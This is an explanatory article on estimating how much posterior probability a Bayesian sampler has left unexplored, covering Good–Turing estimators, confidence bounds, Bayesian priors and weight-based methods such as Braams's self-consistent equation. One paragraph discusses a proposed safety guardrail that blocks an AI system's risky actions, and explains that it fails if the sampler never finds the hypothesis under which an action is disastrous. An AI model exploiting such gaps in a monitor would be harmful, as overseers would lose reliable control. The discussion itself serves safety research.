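# Estimating how much posterior probability a sampler has left unexplored

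## What it means for a sampler to leave posterior mass unexplored

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from data back to whatever produced them. An analyst starts with a set of hypotheses, each a candidate account of how the data arose (some authors say "theories" or "models"), and gives every hypothesis a prior probability before looking at the data. Under each hypothesis the data that in fact turned up had some probability, and statisticians call this number the likelihood of the hypothesis. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data:

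posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood of h) / Z

The product in the numerator is the weight of h. Z, the evidence, is the sum of the weights of all the hypotheses in the space. It is also called the normalising constant or, in physics, the partition function.

Suppose three hypotheses A, B and C each have a prior of 0.1, and their likelihoods are 60, 20 and 10. (Likelihoods can exceed 1 here because only their ratios affect the posterior, so the units are arbitrary.) The weights are then 6, 2 and 1. A is exactly three times as probable as B, whatever other hypotheses exist, but A's absolute probability depends on Z, the total weight of all hypotheses in the space.

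When there are few hypotheses, a computer can add up the weights of all of them. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, studied how to choose which of p measured quantities belong in a regression. Each hypothesis is a subset of the p candidates, so there are 2<sup>p</sup> hypotheses. They computed every weight in about 7 seconds for p = 15 and about 5 minutes for p = 20, on a workstation of the time, by stepping through the subsets so that each differed from the last by one member. They judged the method feasible up to about p = 25. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito (2011), in *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces*, later reached p = 35 with parallel computing. But each additional candidate doubles the work. At p = 40 there are about 10<sup>12</sup> hypotheses, and a list of them would fill 5 terabytes. García-Donato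 and Martínez-Beneito also had a data set with 65 candidates, for which they had no exact answer for comparison.

### Samplers and modes

Beyond that size, analysts use a sampler, an algorithm that outputs hypotheses one after another, ideally each with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. The simplest case is independent draws from the posterior, where no draw depends on earlier ones. Much of the theory assumes independent draws, but samplers seldom produce them in practice.

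The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step through the space of hypotheses. In its simplest form, the Metropolis algorithm, each step proposes a random neighbour of the current hypothesis. If the neighbour has the higher weight, the chain moves there. If it has the lower weight, the chain moves with probability equal to the neighbour's weight divided by the current hypothesis's weight, and otherwise stays put. For example, a chain at B always moves when A is proposed, while a chain at A moves to a proposed B with probability 2/6. Provided the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it visits hypotheses in proportion to their weights in the long run. The method is usable only because Z cancels out of every ratio, but this also means that Z can remain unknown however long the chain runs.

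Other samplers use a neural network trained to turn random noise into draws. A normalising flow does this with a chain of reversible transformations, and a diffusion sampler does it with many small random steps. Each draw takes little compute after training, but the draws follow whatever distribution the training produced, which may not be the posterior.

All of these have trouble moving between modes, which are regions of high posterior probability separated by regions of low probability. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) define a mode practically, as a well-separated region that a chain does not leave within any feasible run. Chains get stuck because of the Metropolis rule. To cross the valley between two modes, a chain must take many downhill steps in a row, and the algorithm may reject each of these but accepts every step back uphill. In *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal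 Distributions*, Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025) show that for chains making only local moves, the crossing time typically grows exponentially with both the number of dimensions and the distance between the modes.

The failure can be hard to see from the output. In *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025) built a test distribution with two humps, one holding about two thirds of the probability and the other a third, and tested whether various samplers could recover that split. Once the valley between the humps was deep enough, the local chains stayed in the hump where they had started, and repeated runs gave exactly the same wrong split. Normalising flows fitted to the target also lost a hump, except where the humps nearly touched and the dimension was low. The samplers failed even though the target was deliberately easy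 compared with similar problems and the experimenters had tuned them using true draws, which nobody has in a real problem.

### The found set and the mass outside it

The found set S contains every hypothesis that the sampler has drawn or evaluated at least once. It includes rejected proposals because a Metropolis chain has to compute a proposal's weight before rejecting it, and there is no reason to throw that weight away. *Rejoinder for the discussion of the paper "A novel algorithmic approach to Bayesian Logic Regression"* (2020) makes this point about a chain that jumps between modes, where an estimate built on weights can use all the models the search has visited, whether or not the chain accepted them.

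Braams (2026), in *Estimating the missing mass, partition function or evidence*, gives the notation. V is the sum of the weights in the found set, W is the sum of the weights outside it, and Z = V + W. The unexplored mass is the share of the posterior that lies outside the found set:

U = W / Z = W / (V + W)

The analyst calculates V by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis found and adding up the results, counting each hypothesis once however often it was drawn. Braams remarks that statisticians "may find this to be cheating", since in an ordinary statistical problem the true relative probabilities of the items in the sample are unknown. In Bayesian computation, the analyst can calculate them for every draw.

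W is a sum over hypotheses that nobody has looked at. The weight of any one of them can be computed, so the difficulty is knowing where to look. Finding the heavy ones amounts to finding the remaining modes, and Grenioux and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search for modes is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe. Łatuszyński and colleagues add that there doesn't seem to be a satisfactory theory of how to find all the modes, or even of when the task is feasible.

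In some problems, even V is uncertain. If a hypothesis has adjustable parameters, its likelihood is an average over their possible values, and only certain priors give that average in closed form. On a continuous space, single points have zero probability, so the "hypotheses" have to be regions, and the weight of a region is an integral. Grenioux and colleagues describe estimating such integrals in high dimension as an open challenge even when the location of the mode is known. V is exact, and only W is in doubt, when the hypotheses are discrete and their weights can be computed.

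Now suppose that a sampler makes ten draws, and that A, B and C are all it finds.

| Hypothesis | Times drawn | Prior | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Found set | 10 | 0.3 | | V = 9 |

The hypotheses outside the found set share the remaining 0.7 of the prior. If their weights add up to 1, then Z = 10 and U = 0.1, so the search has found 90% of the posterior mass. If they add up to 91, then Z = 100 and U = 0.91, so the search has missed 91% of it. V is 9 in both cases. The *Rejoinder* treats V as a measure of the quality of a search. V is good for comparing two searches of the same space, where a larger V is better, but calculating the fraction found also requires Z. *Mode jumping MCMC for Bayesian variable selection in GLMM* (2016) scores search algorithms by 1 − U, the share of the posterior that the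 visited models hold. Where the space is small enough to enumerate, it can also compare these scores with the best score that any set of that many models could reach.

*A subsampling approach for Bayesian model selection* (2022) compares two common ways of turning a sampler's output into probabilities. The first uses the frequency of visits, which gives A a probability of 6/10. The second, the renormalised estimate, divides each weight by V, which gives A 6/9. Renormalising ignores U, because it assumes that every unvisited hypothesis has probability zero. It therefore inflates the probability of every found hypothesis by a factor of Z/V, or 1/(1 − U). With U = 0.1, the error is 11 per cent. With U = 0.91, the true posterior probability of A is 0.06, and the renormalised estimate is eleven times the true value.

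The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Between the renormalised distribution and the true posterior, this distance is exactly U. The event "the truth is in the found set" has probability 1 under the renormalised distribution and 1 − U under the true posterior, and no event has a larger difference. U is therefore also the largest error that renormalising can cause in the probability of any event.

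Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. *A subsampling approach for Bayesian model selection* reports that renormalised estimates typically converge faster than visit frequencies. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito found that visit frequencies generally did better in their examples, which they attributed to frequencies being unbiased when the draws come from the posterior. Both can be right. Renormalising removes the noise in the visit counts but leaves the error from U, and which of the two is larger depends on how much the search has missed.

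### Quantities that are easy to confuse with U

The quantity most similar to U is the missing mass. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) defines it as the total probability of everything absent from a sample, under the distribution that the sample came from. (Braams uses the term for W itself, before dividing by Z.) The Good–Turing estimator of missing mass is the number of hypotheses drawn exactly once divided by the number of draws. If the draws come from the posterior and the found set contains only drawn hypotheses, missing mass and unexplored mass are equal. Otherwise they can differ by as much as any two probabilities can.

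Suppose that U is 0.91 in the running example. Ten independent draws from the posterior would all land on A, B or C with probability less than one in ten billion. But a chain confined to a mode consisting of A, B and C would land on them every time. The distribution this chain samples gives no probability to anything else, so its missing mass is zero, and even a perfect estimate of that missing mass would not help estimate U.

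The number of unvisited hypotheses is different from their posterior mass. In variable selection the analyst knows the number exactly, since it is 2<sup>40</sup> minus the few that the search has visited, but it hardly constrains the mass. If a trillion unvisited hypotheses have a weight of 10<sup>-13</sup> each, they add 0.1 to the 9 of the running example, and U is about 0.01. A single unvisited hypothesis with a weight of 91 brings U to 0.91. Ecologists face the same two questions when they ask how many species remain undiscovered and how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new one, and answering one does not answer the other.

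Unexplored mass doesn't include explanations of the data that nobody put into the hypothesis space. Z is a sum over the space the analyst defined, so U can be zero while every hypothesis in the space is false. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that the true theory lies in the space and has a prior above zero. Estimates of unexplored mass can't test that assumption, because they concern only how well a sampler has covered a given space.

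### Why the missed hypotheses matter for estimates of harm

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the action might be too dangerous, and they propose to judge the danger by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. They compare this to a committee whose members hold rival theories, one of them correct, though nobody knows which. Anyone who heeds the most worried member can't underestimate the risk, provided the member with the correct theory is on the committee. The guardrail can therefore fail if the sampler never reaches the hypothesis under which the action is disastrous, because the highest risk among the hypotheses it did find may be reassuringly low. Bengio and colleagues list the efficient search for a cautious theory, and the effect of approximation error, among their open problems.

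So it would be useful to know how large U is without enumerating the space, and people hold four kinds of view on whether and how this can be done. Some estimate U from the draws, reasoning that if nearly all of them repeat earlier ones, there is little left to find. Others, including Braams, prefer to use the known weights of the found hypotheses, which contain information that the counts alone lack. Sceptics reply that an undrawn hypothesis could have almost any weight, so no bound on U holds without assumptions about the posterior or the sampler. Those who still want a guarantee look to facts about the whole hypothesis space, such as the total prior probability of the unfound hypotheses and the highest possible likelihood.

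## Estimating the missing mass from hypotheses drawn only once

The oldest method for estimating what a sample has missed uses only counts and began in wartime codebreaking, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. The German navy's Enigma key included a three-letter sequence, which the operator picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. Operators tended to open the book at the same places, for instance where the binding had creased, so they often reused entries. Alan Turing had a sample of used entries and wanted the probability that the current, unknown entry was among them. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission. Turing also had a simple argument for why the formula works, but Good later forgot it, according to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) in *Confidence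 Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*.

Ecologists had been working on a similar problem. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the numbers of rarely seen species to learn about the unseen part of an animal population, and how Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample and his words as the species. For a sampler, the species are hypotheses and the specimens are draws. From here on, we assume that the draws are independent and come from the posterior itself, so the missing mass equals U.

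### Leaving out one draw at a time

The missing mass is the probability that one more draw would produce a new hypothesis. The analyst can estimate it by treating each of the n existing draws in turn as the next one and checking whether its hypothesis occurs among the other n − 1. If it doesn't, the draw counts as new and its hypothesis is a singleton. The share of new draws is therefore the number of singletons divided by n, which is the Good–Turing estimator. Hsu derives it this way and describes it as a form of leave-one-out cross-validation, the usual way of testing a prediction on data that wasn't used to make it.

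In the running example, the sampler drew A six times, B three times and C once. Only C is a singleton, so the estimate of the missing mass is 1/10. Braams then estimates the evidence by dividing V by the share found, which gives Z = 9/0.9 = 10 and W = 1. These are the true values in the first of the two earlier cases, where U was 0.1.

The estimator has a small upward bias because each of these tests compares a draw with n − 1 others instead of n. A hypothesis with posterior probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> over all hypotheses. The expected number of singletons divided by n is the sum of p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, which is slightly larger and equals the expected missing mass of a sample one draw shorter. McAllester and Schapire show that the gap equals the expected total probability of the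 singletons divided by n. Since that probability cannot exceed 1, the bias is at most 1/n, or 0.0001 for 10,000 draws. This bound holds for any number of hypotheses and any shape of posterior.

The counts of hypotheses already found can be used to estimate the posterior mass of those not yet found. If the missing mass sits in one hypothesis, it is very unlikely to be large, because 10,000 independent draws would miss a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.001 only about once in 22,000 attempts. If the mass is scattered over a trillion hypotheses, each with almost no chance of being drawn, some of them will still keep appearing, a different one each time. If together they hold half of the posterior, about half of the draws will be singletons, meaning hypotheses drawn only once.

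The method also needs no weights, so it works where the likelihood is too hard to compute. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the estimate on a uniform and a geometric distribution over 100 symbols. It closely tracked the true missing mass, and it varied less across 100 trials as the number of draws grew.

### How far a single estimate can be from the truth

A small bias means that the estimate is about right on average over many samples. An analyst has one sample, and wants to know how far off this one might be. McAllester and Schapire proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

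missing mass ≤ singletons/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

whatever distribution the draws come from. The constant 2√2 + √3 is about 4.56, and it comes from adding up three fluctuations. Replacing one draw by another changes the share of singletons by at most 2/n. It also changes the missing mass of the improbable hypotheses, those with probability 1/n or less, by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single draw can move far, then limits how far each strays from its average, and each contributes a √2. The more probable hypotheses that happen to be missing need a separate argument, which contributes the √3. The 3 inside the logarithm comes from sharing the error probability δ among the three.

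Suppose a sampler has made 10,000 draws and every hypothesis it found has turned up at least twice, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. With δ = 0.05, the second term is 4.56 × √(4.09/10,000), or 0.092, so the bound still allows up to 9% of the posterior to be missing. This term shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of draws. It is 0.0092 after a million draws and reaches 0.001 after about 85 million. For the ten draws of the running example, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing.

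The formula gives only an upper bound on the missing mass. McAllester and Schapire also give a two-sided bound, but its margin at 10,000 draws is 0.79. Chang and colleagues say this bound stimulated a lot of research but is useless in practice.

Typical errors are far smaller than these guaranteed limits. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) showed that the Good–Turing estimator's mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimate and truth, is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for the worst-case distribution, ignoring terms that vanish faster than 1/n. *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (Acharya, Bao and colleagues) narrowed this to exactly 0.608/n. At 10,000 draws, taking the square root gives a typical error of at most 0.0078, about a twelfth of the confidence margin.

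The minimax risk is the worst-case squared error of the best possible estimator. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that it is at least 0.25/n, and Acharya and colleagues raised this lower bound to 0.570/n, so no estimator can reduce the worst-case squared error of Good–Turing by more than about 6%. Acharya and colleagues suspect that some reduction is possible, because they have a better estimator for the case where Good–Turing does worst, in which all hypotheses are equally probable.

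But somebody who has found few singletons needn't worry about this worst case. It occurs when there are about 1.17 times as many equally probable hypotheses as draws. About 43% of the mass is then missing, so an error of 0.0078 hardly matters.

### Sharper bounds when singletons are few

The error formula behind these results shows what happens away from the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues found that the mean squared error is approximately 1/n times the expected value of

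2D/n + (S/n)(1 − S/n)

where S is the number of hypotheses drawn once and D the number drawn twice. When both are small compared with n, the squared error is much less than 1/n. The upper bound of McAllester and Schapire can't benefit from this, because its margin is the same whatever the counts.

Later bounds do use the counts. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, derive an interval that also holds for every distribution, but its width depends on the number of distinct hypotheses in the sample. If the 10,000 draws without singletons contain ten distinct hypotheses, the upper limit is 0.020, and if they contain a thousand, it is 0.050. They describe their constants as slightly too pessimistic. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*,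 relate the fluctuations to the numbers of hypotheses drawn exactly twice and at least twice, and give intervals for when the number of draws is random. For small samples, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues report a stronger bound on the missing mass than earlier ones based on Good–Turing.

Keeping some draws back as a test is a simple way to get a tighter limit. If the found set is fixed after the first 5,000 draws and u is the mass outside it, the next 5,000 draws all land inside the set with probability (1 − u)<sup>5000</sup>, which drops below 5% once u exceeds 0.0006. So if the test draws contain no new hypotheses, the analyst can put the missing mass below 0.0006 with 95% confidence, for any posterior. This is about 150 times tighter than 0.092, from the same number of draws. The drawback is that the second half of the sample is used for testing, though any new hypotheses in it still join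 the found set.

The limit from test draws is roughly 3 divided by the number of test draws, so it falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. No method can do much better in general. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, proves an upper bound on the missing mass that adds a multiple of the expected missing mass of a much smaller sample to a multiple of ln(1/δ)/n. He argues that the second term is unavoidable unless the probabilities of the hypotheses have a large gap somewhere. His result shows how fast the error can shrink, but the bound isn't practical to compute from a sample, because the first term depends on the unknown distribution and the constant in the second is about 7,000. At 10,000 draws, the second term alone exceeds 1.

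For practical use, Chang and colleagues compared approximate confidence intervals based on the estimator's behavior in large samples. Their Normal interval is the Good–Turing estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(S + 2D)/n. It fails badly when no hypothesis has been drawn exactly once or twice, the case that matters most here, because it shrinks to the single value zero and so implies that no mass could be missing. Their Poisson interval treats the number of singletons as a count of rare events and never shrinks to a point. With no singletons in 10,000 draws, it runs from 0 to 0.00037. They recommend the Poisson interval when √(S + 2D) is less than 2 and the Normal interval otherwise.

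In simulations with 5,000 samples for each setting, this switching rule generally came closest to the intended 95% coverage or exceeded it. The intervals with proven guarantees were much wider and contained the true missing mass nearly every time. For the running example, the rule gives the Poisson interval, which runs from 0.003 to 0.56. So when ten draws give an estimate of 1/10, the sampler could have missed almost none of the posterior or half of it.

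The upper limits below are for 10,000 independent draws that contain ten distinct hypotheses and no singletons.

| Method | Upper limit on the missing mass | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire | 0.092 | 95%, any distribution |
| Favaro and Naulet | 0.020 | 95%, any distribution |
| 5,000 test draws, none of them new | 0.0006 | 95%, any distribution |
| Poisson interval of Chang and colleagues | 0.00037 | approximate, upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |

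### Why small errors can still be large relative errors

An analyst with enough independent draws can thus often limit the missing mass to a fraction of a per cent. Telling whether the mass is one in ten thousand or one in a million is harder. Absolute error is an easy standard to meet because the missing mass itself shrinks towards zero as draws accumulate. Favaro and Naulet point out that even an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has an absolute error that vanishes in large samples. They therefore study relative error, the distance between 1 and the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

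Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator of the missing mass is accurate in relative terms for every distribution. Favaro and Naulet proved a version for a fixed number of draws. For any number of draws from two upwards, any estimator, and any tolerance below 100%, there is a distribution for which the relative error exceeds the tolerance with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

No estimator based only on the sample can guarantee a small relative error for the missing mass, as an example with two hypotheses shows. Let A have probability 1 − η and B have probability η, with η far smaller than 1/n. Almost every sample then consists of n copies of A, and the missing mass is η. Because this sample looks the same for every such η, the estimator must return the same number each time. If that number is zero, the relative error is 100%. If it is positive, it is more than twice the missing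 mass whenever η is less than half that number.

The theorem assumes that the draws are independent, that nothing is known about the distribution, and that the estimate depends only on the draws. It doesn't rule out upper limits. In the example with A and B, the limit of 3 divided by the number of test draws is correct because η is below it, but the analyst can't find out how far below.

A steady supply of singletons would restore relative accuracy, and heavy-tailed distributions provide one. The technical condition is regular variation, which means that the number of hypotheses with probability at least x grows roughly like x<sup>−α</sup> as x falls towards zero, for some α between 0 and 1. For example, if the jth-ranked hypothesis has probability proportional to 1/j<sup>2</sup>, then α is 1/2, and the count doubles every time x drops to a quarter of its value. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show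 that under such heavy tails the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the true missing mass converges to 1. The share of singletons among the distinct hypotheses found converges to α, so the analyst can use it to estimate α.

With the 1/j<sup>2</sup> distribution, 10,000 draws yield about 138 distinct hypotheses, about 69 of them drawn only once. The estimated missing mass is therefore about 0.0069. Its typical relative error is about 15% by Chang and colleagues' standard error, and falls to about 5% at a million draws.

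By comparison, when each hypothesis in a posterior is half as probable as the one before, a sampler has about 1.4 singletons on average, however many draws it makes. After n draws, the Good–Turing estimate is still jumping between 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, while the true missing mass is typically also of order 1/n, so the ratio of the two keeps fluctuating as n grows. Posteriors look like this when the data are nearly sufficient to answer the question, so the estimate has poor relative accuracy in the same cases where the search appears to have gone well.

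Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni studied the opposite extreme, in which the distribution changes with the sample size so that no symbol ever appears often. They showed that the Good–Turing estimator is also consistent in this case under a convergence condition.

Favaro and Naulet show that the estimate eventually becomes accurate for any distribution with a heavy, regularly varying tail, but that no fixed number of draws is enough for all such distributions. To guarantee accuracy uniformly after a given number of draws, they need a stronger condition that also controls how quickly the tail approaches its limiting shape. Under that condition, no estimator's worst-case relative error shrinks at a faster rate than Good–Turing's. Both conditions are hard to check for a posterior because they concern hypotheses too improbable to have been drawn. On a finite space, such as the 2<sup>40</sup> subsets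 in variable selection, a power law can hold only over a limited range of probabilities.

### Bayesian estimates and corrections to Good–Turing

Another way to supply the missing information is to assume something about the distribution in advance. A Bayesian estimate of the missing mass starts from a prior over possible distributions and updates it with the counts. (This prior is separate from the prior that the analyst gave to each hypothesis. It describes beliefs about the shape of the posterior that the sampler draws from.)

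Laplace's rule is the oldest example. It adds one imaginary draw to the count of every hypothesis. If the space has d hypotheses and the sampler has found k of them in n draws, the estimated missing mass is (d − k)/(n + d). This is reasonable for a small space, but in a space of 2<sup>40</sup> hypotheses, 10,000 real draws are negligible next to a trillion imaginary ones, and the estimate is about 0.99999999 whatever the sampler has found.

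Mourtada's adaptive version avoids this by adding k/d of a draw to each hypothesis, which makes k imaginary draws in total. The estimate becomes approximately k/(n + k), which is 3/13, or 0.23, for the running example.

Nonparametric priors don't need the number of hypotheses at all. The best known are the Dirichlet process and its generalisation, the Pitman–Yor process, which has two parameters: θ, which governs how readily new hypotheses appear at the start, and σ, between 0 and 1, which governs how heavy the tail is. After n draws with k distinct hypotheses the estimate of the missing mass is

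(θ + σk) / (θ + n)

When σ = 0, this is the Dirichlet process, and the estimate no longer depends on the number of distinct hypotheses. With θ = 1, the running example gives 1/11, or 0.09. Raising σ to 0.5 gives 2.5/11, or 0.23.

The Pitman–Yor formula reduces to the Good–Turing estimate, singletons/n, when θ is zero and σ is estimated by the share of singletons among the distinct hypotheses, as Ben-Hamou and colleagues do for α. Good–Turing can thus be read as a Pitman–Yor estimate whose tail parameter comes from the data. The Bayesian versions also give a complete probability distribution for the missing mass, and a nonzero estimate when there are no singletons. Both depend on the prior being roughly right about the tail.

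A different line of work keeps the counts and tries to improve the formula. Since the bias of Good–Turing is itself a mass that the analyst can estimate, it's possible to subtract an estimate of it, then correct the correction, and so on. The result is

singletons/n − (number drawn twice)/C(n,2) + (number drawn three times)/C(n,3) − …

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) presents this as an estimator of minimal bias. In the running example it gives 0.104 in place of 0.1.

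The bias of the full series is tiny unless one hypothesis holds nearly all the mass, but individual estimates can be absurd. If all ten draws had been A, only the last term would remain, and the estimated probability would be −1. With eleven draws of A, it would be +1. McAllester and Schapire, who derived the identity behind the series, had already warned that such estimators seem to have too much variance for the reduction in bias to be a significant improvement.

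In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) accept some bias in return for a more stable estimate. Because estimates based on a few singletons are unreliable, they pull the Good–Turing estimate towards 0.5, which favours neither a high nor a low missing mass. They pull harder when singletons make up more of the observed mass. In their worked example, they asked a language model one question fifteen times and sorted the answers by meaning. Three of the six meanings occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 0.200. The true missing mass, which they had fixed for the example, is 0.210. Their correction gives 0.204, the Pitman–Yor estimate is 0.200, and the symmetric Dirichlet estimate is 0.167.

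That is a single sample, in which a pull towards 0.5 happened to be in the right direction. Broader evidence comes from 360 experiments on artificial distributions and word counts from Shakespeare and Google's corpus. Vipulanandan and colleagues scored each method by its average error plus a penalty for instability. On the artificial distributions, their method did much better than the Bayesian estimators but only about as well as plain Good–Turing. On the Google word counts, it did better than Good–Turing-type estimators.

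The modest gain is unsurprising because the correction is small. With the settings used, it multiplies the log-odds of the Good–Turing estimate by a factor between 0.97 and 0.99. With 10,000 draws and no singletons, it changes nothing, since an estimate of zero stays at zero.

In that case, with ten distinct hypotheses found, Good–Turing gives 0, the Dirichlet process with θ = 1 gives 0.0001, the Pitman–Yor process with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives 0.0006, and the adaptive version of Laplace's rule gives 0.001. These estimates all use the same draws and differ only because the formulas make different assumptions about unseen hypotheses.

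## Estimating the missing mass from the known weights of found hypotheses

An analyst who has drawn hypothesis C once knows its weight as well as its count, whereas an ecologist who has caught one beetle of a rare species knows only the count. Since C has a weight of 1, it is exactly a sixth as probable as A, and this would still be true if C had been drawn four times. The Good–Turing estimator and its relatives do not use these weights.

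George and McCulloch looked for a small portfolio of stocks that tracks the S&P 500 index. With 50 candidate stocks there were about 10<sup>15</sup> possible subsets, and their chain made 450,000 draws. They listed the 789 subsets whose weight was at least 0.7% of the best one's, and found to their surprise that the chain had visited many of these only once. The visit counts alone could not have distinguished these high-weight subsets from any other subset visited once.

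But the weights determine only ratios of probabilities, so V = 9 does not determine Z. To get Z, the analyst has to combine the weights with evidence from the draws about absolute probabilities, such as how often the draws fall in a known set or how often they repeat. As before, we assume the draws come from the posterior.

### Estimating Z with a second run

If an analyst knows the total weight of a set and can measure its share of the posterior, dividing the first by the second gives Z. George and McCulloch do this in four steps:

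1. Make a short preliminary run, fix the set F of hypotheses that it visits, and add up their weights.
2. Make a second, longer run and count the share of its draws that land in F.
3. Divide the weight of F by this share. The result is the estimate of Z.
4. Add up the weights of all the hypotheses found and divide by the estimate of Z. The result is the total visited probability, which is 1 − U.

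Suppose the preliminary run finds A and B, which together weigh 8. A second run of ten draws lands on A or B eight times and on C twice. A and B's share of the draws is 0.8, so the estimate of Z is 8/0.8 = 10. C weighs 1, so the found set of A, B and C weighs 9. By this estimate, the found set holds 0.9 of the posterior, and U is 0.1.

The analyst has to choose F before the second run. If F were everything the second run visits, all ten draws would land in it. The share would then be 1 and the estimate of Z would be V, which is the renormalised estimate again, with U set to zero.

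If F is everything the first run found, step 2 is the same as the earlier method of keeping back some draws as a test. The analyst can then use the weights to extend the result to any other set whose weights are known, including hypotheses that only the second run found and proposals that the chain rejected. Some samplers evaluate many more hypotheses than they draw. For example, the chain in *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (Taylor-Rodriguez, Womack and Bliznyuk, 2015) computes the weight of every permitted model one term larger or smaller than the current one before it proposes a move.

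The accuracy depends on the share f of the posterior that F holds. With n independent draws in the second run, the typical relative error of the estimate of 1/Z is √((1 − f)/(fn)). With f = 0.8 and ten draws, this is 16%. If nine of the ten draws had landed in F, the estimated visited probability would have been 1.01, which is impossible. Nine or more would land there in about 38% of such runs. Reducing the error to 1% takes 2,500 draws when F holds 80% of the posterior, but 990,000 when it holds 1%. A Markov chain needs more draws because successive draws are usually positively correlated.

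George and McCulloch tested the method on three simulated problems with 15 predictors, where they could enumerate all 32,768 models and so knew the true answer. In the first problem, the data were informative. In the second, several predictors were nearly copies of others or of combinations of others. In the third, the noise was 80 times larger than in the first, so the data contained very little information. The preliminary runs had only 100 iterations each, and the second runs had about 3,000.

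| Problem | Models visited | Estimated visited probability | True visited probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative data | 840 | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Near-duplicate predictors | 1,954 | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| Very noisy data | 2,932 | 20.7% | 16.5% |

The relative errors are about 2%, 6% and 25%. The last is roughly what chance would produce. The visited models in the noisy problem held about 0.0056% of the posterior each, so a hundred of them would hold about half a per cent, and only about 18 of the 3,200 draws would land there. A count of 18 typically fluctuates by about a quarter. The estimate of U is still respectable, at 79.3% against a true 83.5%. Setting U to zero would have given an error of 83.5 percentage points.

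George and McCulloch suggest using the visited probability to decide when to stop a run. Their tests support this for a chain that moves freely through a small space. But the tests are three single runs, and they don't show how the estimate behaves in a space too large to enumerate.

### Braams's self-consistent equation

Braams estimates Z from a single run by considering how likely each found hypothesis was to be found. If a hypothesis has weight w, then n independent draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − w/Z)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to 1 − e<sup>−nw/Z</sup> when w/Z is small. If this probability is one half, the draws miss, on average, one such hypothesis for each one they find, and the analyst can compensate by counting each found one twice. In general, dividing each found weight by its probability of being found and adding up the results gives a total that is correct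 on average. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

The difficulty is that the probabilities of being found depend on Z, which is what the analyst wants to know. Braams therefore looks for the value of Z that agrees with itself:

Z = sum over found hypotheses of w / (1 − e<sup>−nw/Z</sup>)

In the running example, the weights are 6, 2 and 1, and n is 10. Starting from Z = 9, the right-hand side is 9.74. Substituting 9.74 for Z gives 9.87, and repeating the step gives 9.89, where the values settle. With Z = 9.89, A was almost certain to be found and counts as 6.01. B had an 87% chance and counts as 2.31, and C had a 64% chance and counts as 1.57. These add 0.89 to the original total weight of 9, so U is 9.0%, compared with the Good–Turing estimate of 10%.

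Using the exact expression (1 − w/Z)<sup>n</sup> in place of the exponential gives Z = 9.73 and U = 7.5%. The two versions differ most for hypotheses, such as C, that one would expect to draw about once. Braams slightly favours the exact version but says he has no conclusive argument for it.

The equation contains the weights and the number of draws, but not the counts of 6, 3 and 1. Good–Turing would have given zero if the counts had been 5, 3 and 2, and 20% if they had been 8, 1 and 1. Braams's estimate is 9.0% for all three sets of counts.

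Braams also derives the equation from Good–Turing by averaging over the counts that could have occurred. Given that ten draws have found exactly A, B and C, the average number of singletons is 0.84, so the averaged Good–Turing estimate is 8.4%. He approximates this average by treating the counts as independent, which gives his equation. The averaging step, called Rao–Blackwellisation, removes noise because the exact counts give no further information about the missing mass once the weights are known.

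Using the known weights helps most when few singletons remain, which is where Good–Turing had trouble. If 10,000 draws from the earlier posterior, in which each hypothesis is half as probable as the one before, find only the first 13 hypotheses, the true missing mass is 0.00012. Good–Turing gives zero for a little over a third of such samples and 0.0001 or more for the rest. Braams's equation gives 0.00008 every time, about two-thirds of the true value.

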